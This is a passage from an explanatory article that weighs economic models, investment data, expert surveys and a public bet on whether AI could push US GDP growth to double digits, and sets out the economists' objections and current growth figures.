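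*S*^(−β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the rate of progress. Now let AI do a share *f* of the research. Better software makes that part of the research effort more productive, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

*S*^(*f*−β)

Each improvement speeds up the next if *f* is larger than β, but progress still slows down if *f* is smaller. The best available estimate of β for software is about 1, so AI would have to do practically all software research to set off an explosion through software alone. For computer chips the estimate is 0.2, because chips have improved so much for each additional researcher, so AI would have to do only 20 percent of the research.

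These loops also strengthen each other. Better chips run more AI researchers, who write better software, and higher output pays for more of both. When Davidson and colleagues combine everything, growth explodes if

*f*(production) + *f*(software) + 5 × *f*(chips) + 0.53 × *f*(other research) > 1

where each *f* is the share of tasks in that area that AI does. If the share is the same everywhere, the threshold is 13 percent. A share of 8 percent is already enough to double the long-run growth rate.

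Davidson and colleagues call this threshold "strikingly low" and attribute it to the strong assumption that σ is 1 within each sector, which removes weak links. At that value, a task keeps its share of costs however cheap it becomes, so unlimited progress on a few tasks can raise output without limit. With σ below 1, the tasks that AI can't do would limit the gains from the same progress. Davidson and colleagues also accept that a shortage of people to run physical experiments could hold back chip research.

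The estimate for chips is also fragile, because it comes from half a century in which the industry kept shrinking transistors, and these are now approaching physical limits. If AI did no chip research, it would have to do 40 percent of the tasks in the other three areas to pass the threshold. The software estimate comes from chess programs and computer vision, not from the development of today's leading models. So the 13 percent is best read as an estimate of how much automation would be enough if bottlenecks didn't matter.

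Anthropic's scenarios lead to almost the opposite result, even though Korinek worked on both papers. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. The model assumes that research receives the same slowly rising share of GDP with or without AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy larger. When GDP is about 30 percent higher, so is the research budget, and the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. Such small additions take decades to build up. New ideas in the model also never improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues included any self-improvement of AI in the assumed savings per task, and they consider their research effect a likely lower bound.

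The two papers therefore disagree little about the evidence. Davidson and colleagues model the feedback from research to AI but not the bottlenecks, and Anthropic's model does the reverse. A forecast of how automated research would affect growth requires both, and its result would depend on how much research AI can do without human labor.

### Reading the future from investment

Another way to estimate AI's effect is to ask what companies must believe to spend so much on it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the paper forecasts $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. The total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion.

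They assume that these firms expand until the last dollar invested just earns its required return. A firm that becomes *x* times as productive then wants *x* times as much capital. Computing equipment wears out at 25 percent a year, so spending of $155 billion implies that the firms owned about $620 billion of capital before the boom. Over four years they must replace what wears out, first at the old size and then for three years at the new one, and also pay for the expansion:

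2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 0.75*x*)

This gives an *x* of about 2.7. The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of American output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percent to GDP.

Wachter and Wachter reach higher numbers by assuming a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Added to GDP by 2030 | Added growth a year, 2024–2030 |
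|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 19.7% | 2.6% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2% | 6.8% |

The last column compounds the growth over seven years, whereas Wachter and Wachter divide the total by seven, which gives 8.3 percent for the last row. Even with ordinary growth of 2 percent added, two further booms would leave average growth just short of 10 percent, though growth in single years around 2030 could exceed it. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not as estimates. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, treats the case without further booms as the useful benchmark and the other two as tail scenarios.

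Wachter and Wachter also infer a long-run growth rate of about 7 percent from share prices. This rate applies only once AI makes up nearly the whole economy. In their simulations without a further boom by 2030, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, or a little over 1 percent a year.

The paper also compares its results with Amodei's "country of geniuses", which it interprets as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after 2027 in the paper's model. Reaching it would take three further booms, one more than the paper's most extreme scenario allows.

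The 2.7 figure measures a real gain in productivity only if the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the companies may be wrong, and cite the late 1990s, when telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted. The companies may also be racing one another, each spending as if it will win most of the market. As a check, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm separately and get figures from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that each firm expects a large gain, but most will be wrong if they are all counting on the same customers. The 2.7 figure could also be too low, because cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest less than the technology justifies.

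The timing assumption is harder to accept. In the model, companies respond to a jump in productivity that had already happened by 2024, and they don't foresee the later booms. Real companies are building data centres largely for AI systems that don't exist yet. If part of that spending is a bet on the later booms, adding them to the 2.7 counts them twice and overstates the growth that the investment implies.

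## How have economists answered the forecasts, and what has been said in reply?

Moll and Imas gave the most direct answer to Amodei, arguing in September 2026 that growth of 10 to 15 percent is improbable. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and expect its abilities to keep growing explosively. They also accept that growth theory sets no upper limit on growth. In a textbook model, extra machines become less useful because there are too few workers to run them, and automation removes that constraint. They object to the timing, because they consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast.

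They were also answering bolder claims. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year. The phrase could also mean slower growth, since two doublings in a decade require only about 15 percent a year.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

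- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

If each assumption had an independent 60 percent chance of being true, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time, but the assumptions are not independent. Capable robots, for example, would speed up both automation and laboratory research. Fast growth also doesn't require all five. Anthropic's extreme scenario and Korinek and Suh's model both reach double-digit growth with little or no help from faster research. Automated research matters more for keeping growth high over decades.

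Automated AI research may also run into a shortage of computing power. AI companies lack computing power for experiments more than they lack researchers, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. The article quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If so, a shortage of chips would limit progress even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

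The forecasts assume rapid automation, which depends on firms adopting AI as well as on what AI can do. Moll and Imas stress that AI is different from a million new workers. One difference is that a new worker can take over a whole job, while AI often does only some of its tasks, so firms must reorganise the rest. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who promotes AI, warned at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 that regulation could also limit its economic impact, as Brown (2026) reported in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*. The best reply to these doubts about adoption is that factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, whereas office workers can use AI on the computers they already have. That is a good reason to expect faster adoption in offices, but not in construction or nursing, where automation needs robots.

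The worry about buyers is that automation shifts income from wages to profits, and business owners save more of their income than workers do. Firms might then expect too few customers to justify expanding. But owners' savings can pay for building data centres and power stations, which also counts towards GDP. Growth can continue this way as long as firms expect to find customers eventually.

Cyberattacks are the least convincing obstacle to a decade of fast growth. An attack that stopped the whole economy for a week would cut that year's output by about 2 percent. Lowering a year's growth from 15 percent to 10 percent would take more than two such weeks. Attacks could do more lasting harm by making firms afraid to hand work over to AI.

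### Will people keep buying what machines make?

The assumption about spending is the hardest for optimists to defend. GDP growth is roughly the average growth in everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on each product. If the output of automated goods and services grows by 30 percent a year and everything else grows by 1 percent, GDP growth depends on how people divide their spending between the two.

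| Share of spending on automated goods and services | GDP growth a year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 20% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 3.9% |

The technology is equally good in every row, but growth falls because people spend a smaller share of their money on what machines make cheap. Moll and Imas suggest people could spend the rest on jobs too messy to automate, scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them.

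Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, finds the same pattern in earlier technologies. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), she writes that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. Yet generating electricity now makes up only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting needs that people still have, so a problem stops driving growth once it is solved. She expects value to shift towards human relationships.

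Coyle's figures show that AI companies may end up as a small part of the economy, but Amodei's forecast is about the economy as a whole. Electricity and printing each did a limited range of jobs, whereas AI that could do most jobs would also produce many of the things people wanted next. The same doubt comes up in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell. One speaker says that the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, who worried about machines replacing workers, would be surprised by today's high employment. As automated goods became cheap, people spent the savings on services. But the speaker adds that this was not obvious in advance, and that people could have spent the money on more automated goods.

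Spending on automated products would stay high only if people accepted machines in care, teaching and hospitality, and robots did much of the physical work. Moll and Imas therefore have a strong case against decades of double-digit growth, but a weaker one against a burst of a year or two, because machines could take over many tasks before spending moved elsewhere.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

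Moll has also bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which he and four others agreed to on 15 and 16 August.

| Expects fast growth | Stake | Opponent | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The bet uses this earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession can't decide the outcome. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

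At odds of 4 to 1, someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even by winning one time in five, so MacAskill's side should think the chance of fast growth is above 20 percent and Moll's side should think it is below. The bet reveals little more about their beliefs, since Moll would expect to gain on average whether he thought the chance was 1 percent or 15 percent. The fast-growth side may also need a chance well above 20 percent, because extra money is worth less to people who have become much richer. MacAskill, a philosopher, partly avoids this problem because Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or existential risk if MacAskill wins. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but describes a "genuine and important disagreement".

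The bet's 15 percent threshold leaves much of Amodei's range untested. If income per person grew by 14 percent a year for seven years, it would reach 2.5 times its starting level and Moll would still win. MacAskill could win with a single year of 15 percent growth, even if growth then fell back to 2 percent. He would probably win narrowly under Anthropic's extreme scenario. Its 15.4 percent growth is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary rise of 16.6 percent, and population growth would bring the rise per person closer to 15 percent. The bet also ends in 2033, several years before the period Moll and Imas write about ends.

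### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham thinks the two sides disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In 12 of them, AI adds at most 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two are Korinek and Suh's, at 18 points, and GATE's, at 30. Both of those models include AI that can eventually do every task.

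This pattern fits Cunningham's explanation, but the forecasts differ in too many ways for it to settle the question. Modellers also don't always believe their own results. Cunningham quotes GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he did not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

A better test is to ask people about the economic effects of the same AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey that did this from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

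They asked all respondents to imagine a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and completes years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now. But they also told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use.

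| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2045–2049, own view of AI progress | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile for 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

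Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance, but even assuming it happened, they raised their long-run growth forecast by just one percentage point. Even the AI experts' median forecast was about half the low end of Amodei's range. Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement came more from different views of AI's economic effects than from different views of its progress, and they explicitly reject Cunningham's conclusion.

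Economists explained their low forecasts mainly by slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, also lists ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips among their reasons. Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That record is a reason to start with a low estimate, but the rapid scenario is also unprecedented, so history is a weaker guide to it than usual.

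The survey's first period ends just as the rapid scenario's AI arrives, and its second begins 15 years later. If growth reached 15 percent in the 2030s and then fell back, a forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s could still be correct. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists don't expect permanently explosive growth, but little evidence about whether they expect a temporary boom.

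The sample is also small and unrepresentative. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3 percent, completed a survey that took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference, but such adjustments cannot correct for any unusual interest in the subject among those who took part.

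Cunningham's view may still be right about more powerful AI. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he writes that if computers could do literally everything humans can, "things would go bananas". The survey's rapid scenario covers most tasks, but not all. In models with weak links, that difference can determine whether growth is modest or explosive. People can therefore disagree both about the economics of AI that does most work and about whether AI that does all of it is coming.

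### Why the two sides don't converge

Forecasters have tried to settle this disagreement without success. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. Participants read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' had not changed, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and the two sides still did not converge.

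The article's author, a sceptic of explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to change minds. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces either ordinary growth or an explosion, depending on the assumptions. Readers choose the assumptions they find plausible, based on a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. If this is right, both sides should be less confident than they often sound.

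Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI are optimistic because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, and that some may be engaging in motivated reasoning or may be swayed by elegant mathematics. Amodei worries about a boom confined to Silicon Valley, so he is at least aware that growth there may not extend to the whole economy. Economists may make a similar mistake by extrapolating from two centuries without comparable technology.

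Many economists admit how little they know. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It also calls for urgent work to understand these changes and steer AI to benefit society. Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the situation to "driving in the fog", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’*.

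The second point sounds much like Hassabis, but the statement gives no growth rate and says only what "may" or "could" happen. Even Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect is among the lowest, signed it. The statement shows that prominent economists take the possibility of a transformation seriously, but it doesn't show that they expect one.

### How AI output can soar while GDP barely moves

The amount of AI work could multiply with little effect on GDP, because GDP counts final goods and services, and much of what AI produces is an input to something else. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI and delivers the same contracts to its clients at the same price. The AI company adds $1 million to GDP, but the law firm's contribution falls by $1 million, because statisticians subtract what a business buys from other businesses. GDP rises only if the law firm produces more or the workers it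 no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Falling prices also make AI's real output harder to measure. Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. If customers respond by using ten times as much, they spend the same amount as before. To turn that spending into real output, statisticians have to estimate how far the price fell, which is difficult when each new model differs from the last.

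How statisticians record AI prices can change measured growth a lot, even if the industry is small. Suppose households' purchases of AI make up 0.5 percent of GDP, and both changes happen in one year. The formula used for US GDP adds about 2.5 percentage points to growth if statisticians record the whole fall in price, and nothing if they record none of it. Free AI services also add nothing, because households don't pay for them.

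Moll and Imas agree that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, so low growth would be weak evidence that AI had done little good. But it would still count against Amodei's forecast, which is about GDP, and would decide the bet, which relies on the official figures.

### What US growth figures show so far

Official figures show no boom on the scale Amodei describes. Karger and colleagues put average US GDP growth at 2.39 percent a year for 2021 to 2025, and recent growth in total factor productivity at 0.97 percent. GDP growth would have to roughly double to reach even the 4 to 5 percent Moll and Imas suggest.

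Economists disagree about whether a smaller effect is visible. Imas saw signs of one in March 2026, but on 27 November Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that "we're still waiting for AI's productivity boom". The Washington think tank CSIS also warns against reading the data too optimistically, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. It notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumed for the first time in February 2026 that AI would raise output per worker. If those gains don't arrive, the government will collect less revenue than it expects.

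Present figures can't rule out a later boom. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did only 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. Even if AI halved the labour cost of that work, total output would rise by only about 0.4 percent, spread over several years. Statisticians often revise a single quarter's growth rate by more than that. Building data centres also adds to GDP before the AI inside them produces anything, so a modest rise in growth could reflect construction instead of productivity. Data for 2028 and 2029 will be a much better test, because most of the productivity gain in Anthropic's extreme scenario comes in those two years.
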